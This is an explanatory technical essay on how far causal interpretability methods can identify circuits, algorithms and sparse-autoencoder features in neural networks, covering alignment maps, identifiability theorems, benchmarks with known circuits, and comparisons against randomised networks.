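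The inputs on which this alignment worked were mostly prompts where $o_1 \land o_2$ was false. On those prompts, the final answer equals $o_3$, so an activation that holds only $o_3$ appears to hold the answer. This fits the overall score, since random swaps agree with the crude algorithm 81% of the time if the three comparisons are independent and the location holds only $o_3$.

Li and colleagues then treated $o_1 \land o_2$ as a separate variable and found an almost perfect alignment for it elsewhere in layer 7. They repeated the procedure on an earlier, weaker alignment and identified $o_1$, which completed the formula. The method let them start from a mediocre score and reach a more detailed explanation.

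The reported IIA is also high within the other group, where $o_1 \land o_2$ is true. This is weak evidence, because the final answer is always true there, so swaps between such prompts would give the predicted answer even if the location held only $o_3$. Choosing the inputs on which an explanation works is also risky, since almost any explanation works on some inputs. The classifier guards against this because it has to recognise suitable inputs before anyone tests swaps on them. In this task, classifiers based on the truth of the three comparisons and classifiers based on SAE features both succeeded on new prompts and mostly agreed with each other.

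A different formula, such as $(o_1 \lor o_3) \land (o_2 \lor o_3)$, can still give the same answer as the recovered one for every prompt while using different intermediate results. A good alignment for $o_1 \land o_2$ supports the recovered formula, but to rule out the alternative, a researcher would also have to search for $o_1 \lor o_3$ with the same kind of map and fail to find it.

### Accepting several explanations

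A researcher may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that one could judge explanations by whether they help predict or control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make identical predictions.

This works well for the copying network, where a researcher can predict the output after a swap using whichever order of addition is most convenient. It works less well for the network with the idle unit. A researcher who believed that $u$ carried the sum of $a$ and $b$ to the output might remove $u$ to stop the network from adding, but the network would still add correctly. The explanation predicts the results of the swaps used to test it but not the effect of this deletion.

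Control is also a weak standard when the alignment map is unrestricted. Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem guarantees perfect control of the network in the algorithm's terms. But the map in the proof already contains the algorithm's output for every swap, so using it to control the network is much like overwriting the network's output.

Some rival explanations, such as the rewritten causal models in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, differ so little that choosing between them is pointless. For most purposes, an algorithm that stores $2S$ and halves it later is the same explanation as one that stores $S$. Researchers can treat such variants as one explanation, provided they state which differences they are ignoring.

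### What the surviving explanations have in common

Explanations that pass the same tests must agree on the results of those tests. In the copying network, the output after a swap of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is 12 on the pair of inputs used above, whichever algorithm the researcher prefers. The average effect of such swaps over a stated set of inputs is equally well established, apart from sampling error.

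Surviving explanations may also agree about interventions that nobody has tried. All three orders of addition imply that raising $h_1$ by 1 raises the output by 1, so a researcher can predict this effect without choosing among them. As with the candidate models that Khanzadeh and colleagues certified, such agreement is reliable only if the candidates include a correct one.

Sometimes a single, more detailed model accounts for all the explanations that pass the tests. In the copying network, that model is $y = h_1 + h_2 + h_3$. Each of the three algorithms comes from grouping two of its terms, but the model itself does not specify an order of addition. For the network with the idle unit, the detailed model is $y = t$, in which $u$ has no effect.

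Some refutations also hold under every alignment map. The first adding network cannot implement the algorithm that needs $b + c$, because its hidden layer no longer distinguishes inputs that the algorithm treats differently. A low IIA after a search is weaker evidence against an algorithm, since the search may have missed a good map or used too narrow a class of maps.

Competing circuit explanations overlap in the components that appear in every working circuit. If a neuron appeared in all 85 perfect XOR circuits, deleting it would break every one of them, and the researcher could call it necessary under that kind of ablation. In a large network, nobody can list all the circuits, so a component that appears in every known circuit may be missing from one that the search overlooked.

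A claim about an algorithm is therefore safest when it specifies the map and the inputs. For the trained 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the evidence supports the claim that, on sentences with familiar names, a linear edit in the middle layer can switch the model's answer between two names almost exactly as the name-order algorithm predicts. The evidence does not establish that the model normally chooses the name by first computing whether the order is ABAB or ABBA.

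## Can the features themselves be identified?

A researcher who tests an algorithm has to specify its variables, while one who uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes them from a learned dictionary. A claim such as "this feature drives the output" then assumes that the feature is a well-defined variable, which another dictionary trained on the same activations would also contain.

Suppose a layer's activations are two independent normal variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the output is $y = z_1 + z_2$. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives

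$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

These are also independent normal variables with variance 1, and $y = \sqrt{2}\,u$. Two features affect the output in the first description, but only $u$ does in the second. The recorded activations are distributed the same way in every direction, so no amount of data favours either pair of axes.

Interventions don't show which of the two descriptions to choose either, because every edit in one has an exact translation in the other, as with the two sets of variables for the absolute-value network.

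### Nonlinear mixing

The round cloud is a special case. If the points instead fill a square evenly, the rotated variables are no longer independent, because $v$ must be 0 when $u$ is at its maximum. Researchers can therefore recover the original axes when the activations are a linear mixture of independent, non-normal variables.

This fails if the mixture can be nonlinear. Suppose we have two independent variables with any continuous distributions, and at one data point the first is at its 84th percentile and the second at its 50th. On a standard normal distribution, those percentiles correspond to the values 1 and 0. Rotating by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.71, and converting back puts both new variables at their 76th percentile. Doing this for every point produces two new variables that are independent and have the same distributions as the originals, although each depends on both originals.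 A nonlinear mixing function can reverse these steps, so both pairs explain the data equally well. Joshi and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Hyvärinen and Pajunen for the general result that hidden variables can't be recovered from such data without further assumptions.

Independence is also a poor assumption for meaningful concepts. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sink and a mirror, which tend to appear in the same photographs. The paper drops the independence assumption and uses interventions instead.

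### Interventions on hidden variables

Causal representation learning is the study of when data determine hidden causal variables. Researchers assume that hidden variables $Z$ produce the observations $X$ through a mixing function $f$, so that $X = f(Z)$. They see only $X$. An intervention changes how one hidden variable is generated but leaves $f$ unchanged. A perfect intervention removes the variable's dependence on its causes, while a soft one only changes that dependence.

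Squires and colleagues show with two hidden variables why each one needs its own intervention. In the first model, $Z_2$ is pure noise and $Z_1 = -Z_2 + \text{noise}$, and the researcher observes

$$X_1 = -2Z_1 + 2Z_2, \qquad X_2 = 2Z_1 - Z_2.$$

In the second model, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent, with $X_1 = -2Z_1 + 4Z_2$ and $X_2 = 2Z_1 - 3Z_2$. Substituting for $Z_1$ shows that the two models generate identical data. They still do after an intervention that cuts the variance of $Z_2$ from 1 to 1/4, so the researcher can't tell whether $Z_2$ affects $Z_1$.

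A perfect intervention on $Z_1$ that leaves its noise unchanged distinguishes the two models. In the first model, it lowers the variance of $X_2$ from 13 to 5. In the second, $Z_2$ alone contributes 9 to that variance, so no intervention on $Z_1$ could lower it to 5.

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to nonlinear mixing but assumes normally distributed noise. Neither result requires the researcher to know which variable each intervention changed.

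| Result | Mixing function | Hidden variables | Interventions, in addition to ordinary data | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear, with no information lost | Linear causal model | A perfect one on every variable | The variables and their causal graph, up to order and scale |
| Squires and colleagues | The same | The same | A soft one on every variable that changes how it depends on its causes | Which variables are upstream of which |
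| Buchholz and colleagues | Any differentiable function that loses no information | Linear causal model with normal noise | A perfect one on every variable | The variables and their causal graph, up to order and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | The same | The same | A soft one on every variable, other than a change in its noise alone | Which variables are upstream of which |

Soft interventions can also need a stronger no-cancellation assumption. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) explains that, under linear mixing, a combination of hidden variables can cancel an intervention's effect on a downstream variable.

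Recovery "up to permutation and scaling" means finding the right variables without their original order or units. If the hidden variables are temperature and rainfall, the result may list rainfall first, in inches instead of millimetres, and may reverse the sign of temperature. The effect of raising a feature by one unit therefore depends on the choice of unit, but the feature's contribution on a given input does not. For example, a feature with value 3 and an effect of 2 per unit contributes 6. Halving the unit changes the value to 6 and the effect per unit to 1, so the contribution is still 6.

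These theorems assume that the researcher knows the exact distribution under every intervention, which would take unlimited data. The rotation example gives an idea of the finite-sample cost. Suppose an intervention changes the variance of one hidden variable from 1 to $s$. The cloud becomes an ellipse, and one of its axes is the direction of that variable. With $n$ samples, the standard error of the estimated angle is approximately

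$$\frac{1}{|s - 1|}\sqrt{\frac{s}{n}} \text{ radians}.$$

With 10,000 samples and $s = 2$, this angle is 0.8 degrees. With $s = 1.1$ it is 6 degrees, and reducing it to 0.8 degrees would take about 550,000 samples. A weak intervention can therefore identify a feature in principle but leave its direction imprecise in practice.

### Language-model activations

Language models meet few of these conditions. The theorems concern interventions on the hidden causes of the data, but a researcher who steers a model edits its activations. The researcher would already need to know a hidden variable's direction to change that variable alone, and the theorems were supposed to provide that direction. Editing the text avoids this problem, but few edits change only one variable. Replacing "John" with "Mary" changes the name's gender and how common it is.

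The number of interventions is another obstacle. A dictionary of 16,384 features would need at least that many interventions, or about 164 million samples at 10,000 per intervention. The assumption of normal noise is also doubtful, because many properties of a text, such as whether a quotation is open, are either present or absent.

The most serious problem is that both theorems require at least as many observed dimensions as hidden variables, while researchers use SAEs because they expect more features than dimensions. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses an SAE with 65,536 features for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. Linearly mixing that many variables into 2,304 dimensions loses information.

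SAEs rely on sparsity to make up for this. Suppose a two-dimensional layer has three features, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activation $(1, 1)$ could mean that the first two are both active at strength 1, or that only the third is active, at strength 1.41. Sparsity favours the second interpretation, which is wrong whenever the first two features were active together.

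If the directions are close to perpendicular, such ambiguities disappear. By a standard theorem on sparse descriptions, a description with $K$ active features is the sparsest one possible, and no other is equally sparse, if

$$K < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{M}\right),$$

where $M$ is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two features. Miller and colleagues allow 20 active features, so $M$ would have to be below 0.026. But for 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, geometry alone forces $M$ to be at least 0.020. The guarantee therefore requires an almost perfect arrangement of directions, and it covers only the reading of a known dictionary, not whether the dictionary is right. The features may be recoverable anyway, since the theorem allows for the worst case.

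### Concepts that change together

Some methods use more realistic data. Joshi and colleagues describe one, the sparse shift autoencoder, which two of them introduced with others in 2025. It trains on the differences between the activations of paired texts, where each pair differs in an unknown number of concepts. Under its assumptions, the method identifies the concepts that vary, up to permutation and scaling.

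But the pairs lack overlap if sentiment and topic always change together in the same direction, and the method then cannot separate them. Suppose a change in sentiment moves the activations by $(1, 0)$ and a change in topic moves them by $(0, 1)$. Every difference is then $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$. These lie on one line, so the learned feature will predict and steer both concepts.

A method that looks for the sparsest description can choose the wrong features even when the pairs don't all change the same features. Suppose half the pairs change only sentiment and the rest change both. A dictionary with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ describes every pair with one feature. The intended dictionary needs two features for half the pairs, so a method that relied on sparsity alone would choose the wrong dictionary.

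Even a correctly separated concept, like one found by a probe, may play no part in the network's computation.

### Factors shared by many neurons

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, look for variables in the way neurons influence one another. They assume that many neurons act through a few hidden factors. In this example, three early neurons influence three later ones:

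| Early neuron | Later neurons it influences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| 3 | 5 and 6 |

Two factors explain the pattern. One reads neurons 1 and 2 and writes to 4 and 5, and the other reads neurons 2 and 3 and writes to 5 and 6. Neuron 1 feeds only the first factor, so it influences exactly the neurons that factor writes to. Saulus and colleagues call such a neuron an anchor. They prove that if every factor has an anchor among the neurons it reads and another among those it writes to, the pattern of influence determines the factors up to their numbering. The factors then form a causal abstraction of the neurons, which correctly predicts the effects of setting neurons to fixed values.

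The pattern does not determine the factors' values, because any one-to-one relabelling of a factor's values fits equally well as long as the later neurons undo it. If each factor is a weighted sum of neurons plus a constant, only its scale and a constant shift are undetermined. The shift matters for ablation, because setting a factor to zero is a different edit when the factor is defined as $z$ than when it is defined as $z + 5$.

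The method also needs the no-cancellation assumption to learn the pattern from recordings, and deterministic networks violate that assumption. The known wiring can't supply the pattern, because every neuron in an ordinary layer connects to every neuron in the next, and the method has to find a sparser pattern that fits almost as well.

Saulus and colleagues first tested the method on artificial systems with known factors, selecting the best of 60 trained models for each system. In the setups where theory predicts that the factors can be recovered up to scale and shift, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83. Averages in six of these setups ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Randomly rotated copies of the true factors scored 0.64 to 0.70, so the lower results are only slightly better than a model would score by finding the right space but the wrong axes.

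They then trained five small networks to decide whether a number is divisible by 6, recorded all 96 hidden neurons, and fitted three factors. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. A factor that copied the network's answer would reach only 0.45, so this is good evidence that the networks represent divisibility by 2 separately. The evidence for divisibility by 3 is weak, because the score was 0.32 on a measure that also counts nonlinear dependence, and copying the answer would give about 0.63. Saulus and colleagues did not steer the networks with the factors, and their theory assumes that the researcher knows how many factors there are.

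### Features in blocks

A concept may be spread across several features. For instance, several specific features in a large SAE can replace one general feature of a smaller SAE. A method might then identify the group of features but not the coordinates inside it, a property called block identifiability.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask whether interventions on such groups keep their meaning when the representation changes. They start from a correct causal abstraction in which each concept depends on one block of coordinates. They prove that it stays correct after any invertible change within the blocks, followed by any reordering of the coordinates, provided the researcher translates the interventions to match. No larger class of changes preserves every such abstraction.

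A change of representation that mixes blocks can break the abstraction. Suppose binary coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ each hold one concept, and a second representation stores $y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $y_2 = x_2$. Setting $x_1$ to 0 in the first representation corresponds to copying $y_2$ into $y_1$ in the second, so the edit depends on the current state. Reading the first concept also requires both $y_1$ and $y_2$.

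Researchers should therefore edit whole blocks. If one dictionary stores a concept as $(p, q)$ and another as $(p + q, p - q)$, an edit that sets both coordinates can be translated exactly from one to the other. But setting only the first coordinate to zero means $p = 0$ in the first dictionary and $p = -q$ in the second. Even with a whole-block edit, researchers may have to choose among several settings of the block that represent the same value of the concept.

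Zaghw and colleagues illustrated this with autoencoders trained on artificial data. They translated edits from one model to others trained independently, and compared the results with the exact effect of changing the concept. The normalised squared error was about 0.007 in the original model and 0.009 to 0.012 in the others. But only four of the ten other models had learned the data well enough to include. The architecture also matched the process that generated the data, and the researchers used labelled examples to identify which block held which concept. The theorem also takes the blocks as given, so it doesn't help find them in a language model.

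### Different dictionaries for the same activations

None of these guarantees covers an ordinary SAE. According to Miller and colleagues, a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn substantially different features. Miller and colleagues also cite Leask and colleagues, who cast doubt on whether SAE features are basic units by rebuilding them from a smaller set of features.

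As with unstable circuits, this disagreement alone does not prove non-identifiability, because some training runs may have stopped at poor solutions. But if different dictionaries have the same sparsity and reconstruction error, the SAE's objective can't be used to choose between them.

Even when two dictionaries share a feature that has the same value on every input, it can have different effects. Return to the layer with activations $(z_1, z_2)$ and output $z_1 + z_2$, and compare two ways of writing the activations:

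$$z_1(1, 0) + z_2(0, 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad z_1(1, -1) + s\,(0, 1), \quad \text{where } s = z_1 + z_2.$$

Both dictionaries contain a feature with the value $z_1$. In the first dictionary, raising this feature by 1 adds $(1, 0)$ to the activations and raises the output by 1. In the second, it adds $(1, -1)$ and leaves the output unchanged, because $s$ stays fixed. A description of when a feature is active therefore does not determine its causal effect, which also depends on the direction the dictionary assigns to it.

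### Deleting a single feature

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features tied to one word, which are the easiest to compare across dictionaries. For the causal tests, they selected features whose direction closely matches the model's vector for one token. They deleted each feature by subtracting its contribution from the activations wherever it was active, then recorded the change in that token's logit. As controls, they deleted other features of similar strength from the same SAE.

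Deleting the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than deleting the controls in 178 of 208 tests, with one test per layer for each combination of model and SAE. The table breaks down these results. Its last column gives the share of features whose token kept roughly its previous rank (the rank number at most doubled) when the researchers read the edited layer directly as a prediction.

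| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Tokens that kept their rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

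"Necessary" may overstate these effects, because the tests compare groups of features and many individual features did little. Deleting a feature for a number changed the logit by more than 0.1 in 58% of cases, compared with 13% for ordinary nouns. The measure is also indirect. A feature for "dog" is active mainly on the word "dog", so the logit at that position is the score for "dog" as the next word, which is rarely the right continuation.

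The way Cho and colleagues selected the features might explain part of the effect, since a direction that resembles a token's vector may directly affect that token's logit. They checked this with controls that resembled their tokens equally closely, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine tests.

Cho and colleagues conclude that a feature's causal role depends on the SAE family. The contrast between GemmaScope and LlamaScope is weak evidence for this, because they tested the two families on different models. The better evidence comes from Gemma-3-1B, where one family's features had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers and the other's in 18 of 25. In a comparison of 627 features matched by token on two Gemma models, deleting BatchTopK features disturbed later layers more than deleting GemmaScope features did. The two families use different activation functions, but a controlled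 comparison of similar functions on one layer found the opposite effect, so something else in the training must contribute.

### Editing one feature without disturbing others

A claim about one feature also assumes that changing it leaves the others alone. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 to the first raises the reading along the second by 3. Miller and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting error in a simplified linear model. After an edit of size $\delta$, the part of the bound that the edit causes is proportional to

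$$\delta^2 (d - 1)\mu,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\mu$ is the average squared cosine similarity between different features.

This can't be zero when there are more features than dimensions. In $m$ dimensions, $(d-1)\mu$ is at least $d/m - 1$, which is 27.4 for their SAE. Spread over the 65,535 other features, that gives a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Their edits of size 200 would then shift the reading of a typical other feature by about 4, even with the best possible dictionary. The SAE keeps only the 20 strongest features active, so many of these small shifts would never appear among them.

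Miller and colleagues trained SAEs with a penalty on similar directions, inserted each one into the middle of Gemma-2-2B, and adjusted the model to work with it. They found 12 features for men's first names in each SAE and swapped them in 30 arithmetic problems, which gave 3,960 tests. The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strongest penalty and in 62.2% with no penalty. Accuracy on the arithmetic did not change significantly.

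Other signs of interference improved only slightly. The share of the original answer's words kept in order rose from 76.3% to 77.3%, and with two weaker penalties it was lower than with no penalty. The names were also irrelevant to the arithmetic, so intact reasoning is a weak test of isolation. Because the researchers changed the model to suit the dictionary, the result shows that they can build a model with more separable features, but not that the original model had them.

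One of their examples shows how much a feature's effect can differ from its label. They replaced the feature for "Mike" with one described as being about aquarium capacity and fish populations. The model wrote about Aquaman and still solved the problem.

### Claims that survive a change of dictionary

An edit to the activations is a vector, and its effect does not depend on how we divide that vector into features. We can therefore make claims about the edit without identifying the features, but claims about a feature need more support.

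| Claim | Does it hold under another dictionary? |
|---|---|
| Adding this vector at layer 12 raises the logit by 0.4 on average over these prompts | Yes, because the claim does not mention a dictionary |
| A linear probe can read sentiment from layer 12 | Yes, because the claim concerns the activations themselves |
| Setting this whole block of features to these values changes the answer | Yes, if the other dictionary has a matching block and the researcher translates the edit |
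| Raising this feature by one unit raises the logit by 0.4 | Only with the same direction and the same unit |
| Deleting this feature lowers the logit | Only if the deletion removes nearly the same vector, so the researcher has to repeat the test |
| The model has exactly one feature for this concept | No, because another dictionary may split the concept or merge it with others |
| This feature has no effect on the output | No, because a feature with the same values can have another direction |

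Deleting an SAE feature means subtracting its value times its direction from the model's activations. If a researcher publishes the direction and the rule for computing the value, anyone can repeat the experiment without accepting that the SAE's dictionary is the right one. To support a stronger claim, the researcher can train several SAEs with different initial weights and sizes, look for the feature's closest match in each, and report how often a match exists and how much the effect of deleting it varies.

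## How are causal methods tested against known answers and random networks?

Nobody knows how a trained network produces most of its behaviour, so researchers who find a circuit or feature have no correct answer to compare it with. They can instead test the same method on a network whose mechanism is known because someone built it in or trained it in, and count the method's mistakes. They can also run the method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism it seems to find there is a false positive.

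### Building in a mechanism

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. For example, a program can compute the fraction of letters so far that are "x" by assigning 1 to each x and 0 to every other letter, then averaging these numbers over all positions so far. In the compiled network, an MLP carries out the first step and one attention head the second, so after "x a c x" the head outputs 0.5. A method tested on this network makes an error if it misses this head or falsely includes another.

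InterpBench, a collection of networks that Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, relies on training instead. The researcher chooses an algorithm and assigns its variables to components of the network. Training then penalises wrong answers, both on ordinary inputs and after interchange interventions on the assigned components. It also penalises any change in the output caused by intervening on the other components, which keeps those components out of the mechanism.

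Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used this recipe in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to train a network with six layers of four heads each on indirect object identification. The network follows a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, so the true edges are known. A circuit-finding method scores every edge, and the benchmark reports the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect method gets 1 and guessing gets about 0.5.

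### Comparing methods without a true circuit

The benchmark's other circuit tasks use ordinary language models, where nobody knows the true circuit. They are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. On these tasks it measures circuit faithfulness,

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the full model, -3 when every component has its value from the corrupted input, and 1.5 in the circuit. The faithfulness is then $4.5/6$, or 75%.

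Researchers usually have to choose a circuit size before measuring faithfulness. The benchmark avoids this choice by testing ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between $f$ and 1 across circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of $f$. It can exceed 1 because a circuit that omits components that suppress the correct answer can favor that answer more strongly than the full model does.

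The table compares some methods on indirect object identification. EAP and EAP-IG are the gradient-based approximations used in the studies of circuit stability.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP with values from the corrupted input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
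| EAP-IG, averaging between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, averaging between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The AUROC and the CMD rank the methods differently. Information flow routes compares vectors without intervening on the network. It did as well on the known circuit as the version of EAP-IG that Mueller and colleagues rate best overall, but its CMD was far worse. EAP found the true edges slightly better with average values than with values from the corrupted input, but its CMD was worse with average values. The CMD test ablates with values from the corrupted input, so it favours searches that use the same values.

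Exact patching did worst on the known circuit, with an AUROC of 0.28, although it measures each edge's effect directly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of ablating many together. Too few examples would normally push the AUROC towards 0.5, so there is probably a systematic cause as well. But random scores got 0.44 instead of 0.5, which suggests that small differences on this one network mean little.

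A low CMD is also weak evidence that a method finds good small circuits, because CMD weights every percentage point of circuit size equally. A method whose circuits recovered none of the model's performance with up to 1% of the edges and all of it from 2% onwards would have a CMD of only 0.015. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges, more than many published circuits contain.

### The latest scores

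*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, which were scored on a private test set. The highest CPR for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small was 2.43, from a method that averages the scores of four others. This was a small improvement on exact patching, the best earlier method, which scored 2.39 on the same test set. The paper lists 2.30 for exact patching, but that matches its result on the public test set.

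Another team kept only edges whose scores had the same sign across bootstrap samples, then chose among them with an optimiser. The resulting circuits had a CMD of 0.01 for indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5 but 0.45 for multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where plain EAP got 0.09. The competition's results include no AUROC on the known circuit for any entry, so they don't show whether the new methods find more of the true edges.

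The benchmark also uses IIA to score methods for locating the variables of a proposed algorithm. One team entered two extensions of DAS. In Llama-3.1, the simpler extension raised the average IIA from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for a city's country. It did not improve on DAS for the carried digit in two-digit addition, where it averaged 53% and DAS averaged 54%.

Low scores are hard to interpret here because nobody knows whether the model has the variable. Mueller and colleagues note that the models may not carry digits at all, or may represent the carried digit non-linearly. High scores are also hard to interpret when the maps are flexible, because such maps can match an algorithm even in an untrained model. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls for this reason.

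| Test | Is the true answer known? |
|---|---|
| Transformers compiled with Tracr | Yes, by construction |
| The benchmark's specially trained network | Yes, as far as the training succeeded |
| Circuits in ordinary language models | No, the scores only compare methods |
| Variables in ordinary language models | No, the scores test a proposed algorithm |

### Engineered and ordinary networks

Networks with known circuits are simpler than ordinary ones, partly because people have to design the circuits by hand. The specially trained network has 24 heads and 64 dimensions, compared with 144 heads and 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that most compiled networks also lack the interactions that make patching difficult.

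InterpBench networks are trained by gradient descent, so they may resemble ordinary networks more closely. But their training discourages components with no assigned role from affecting the output, and this would include unplanned backup heads like those in GPT-2. The training also uses interchange interventions to establish the known answer, so the benchmark may favour methods that use similar interventions.

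A method that fails on a network engineered to have a known mechanism has demonstrably made an error, which is a good reason to distrust it on other networks. Success shows that the method can recover a mechanism under favourable conditions. Success would be more informative if researchers added backup and opposing components to the known mechanism.

### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

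The paper gives a similar example using BERT, an early language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The researchers ran it on 300 film reviews and averaged its activations over the words of each review. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

A probe can decode sentiment from a random network because the network still receives the words. The network gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different vectors, and the average of a text's word vectors retains some information about which words occurred. The probe correctly shows that sentiment is decodable. The result is a false positive only if the researcher concludes that the network learned to represent sentiment.

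To test that stronger claim, the paper applies the whole interpretability method to $B$ randomised networks and compares the results with the trained network's. If $T$ is the score of an explanation, such as a probe's accuracy, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T \ge T_{\text{trained}}}{B + 1}.$$

The researchers trained sentiment probes on 1,000 reviews in ordinary BERT and in 20 randomised copies. They then compared the two using a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the trained network were no different from the random ones. Probes on every layer of ordinary BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies.

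BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite that result. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer had to beat every copy to pass at the usual 0.05 level. No layer could have passed after a correction for testing all 12. The gap between ordinary and random BERT also grew in the later layers.

When probes were trained to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, BERT's middle layers did beat the random copies. A third test checked whether Pythia-160M encodes where places are located. The researchers kept the model's learned word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, so the comparison measured what training those layers added. The trained model's last layers did better than the random ones.

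### A permutation test for a circuit

The same formula works for circuits. Suppose a proposed circuit has 40 edges. A researcher draws 99 random circuits of 40 edges from the same network and measures the faithfulness of all 100 on new prompts. If no random circuit matches the proposed one, the p-value is

$$\frac{1 + 0}{99 + 1} = 0.01.$$

If the proposed circuit were just another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come first 1% of the time. If three of the 99 random circuits matched it, the p-value would be 0.04. A p-value of 0.001 would require at least 999 random circuits.

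This test is easy to pass because random circuits perform so badly. In the benchmark, they had a CMD of about 0.75, the score of circuits that recover none of the network's behavior even with half of its edges. Many random sets of 40 edges would not connect the input to the output. A fairer comparison would use connected random circuits with the same number of edges in each layer.

The researcher could also repeat the whole search in 99 randomised networks and compare the best circuit from each with the one from the trained network. This tests whether training produced something the search would not find in a randomised network, while the first test measures whether the chosen edges matter more than others in the same network. Neither test identifies a unique circuit, because two circuits with few edges in common could both beat all 99 alternatives.

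### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with random networks a very low bar and proposes to treat every explanation as an estimated parameter of a statistical model. The quantity to minimise is the explanation's average error over a stated distribution $\mu$ of causal questions:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\text{network}),\, S_e(q))\big].$$

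Here $S_e(q)$ is the answer to question $q$ derived from explanation $e$, and $D$ measures how far it is from the true answer for the network. Suppose there are two equally likely questions, each about the effect of one ablation. If the explanation predicts falls of 1.0 and 0.5 in the logit difference and the measured falls are 1.2 and 0.1, the average absolute error is 0.3.

An interpretability method is then an estimator, with both bias and variance. In a circuit search, the error in EAP's gradient approximation contributes to the bias. The paper also recommends testing against meaningful alternatives. For sentiment, one alternative is that the network merely averages the positive and negative words. A random network represents this alternative poorly because it hasn't been trained to distinguish positive words from negative ones.

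### Controls for sparse autoencoders

The paper cites a 2025 study in which Heap and colleagues found apparently interpretable SAE features in randomly initialised transformers. Random word vectors are a likely explanation for this result too. A feature that is active only on the word "dog" needs only a distinct vector for that word. A clear description of when a feature is active is therefore not evidence that training created it.

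Mueller and colleagues used another control, comparing SAE features with single neurons. They searched for the features or neurons that best carried a given variable. For the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, the average IIA in Llama-3.1 was 58% with SAE features and 66% with neurons. In Gemma-2 it was 51% and 63%. SAE features generally did no better than neurons on the other variables either, though they could still be useful for finding variables nobody has proposed.

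Cho and colleagues had partly known answers for features tied to one word, because such a feature's direction predicts which word should activate it. In LlamaScope SAEs, all 2,872 of these features were active on the predicted word at least once in 4,096 texts. Deleting the feature lowered that word's logit in 88.3% of cases. The direction predicts only the word, so these tests cannot confirm what the network uses the feature for.

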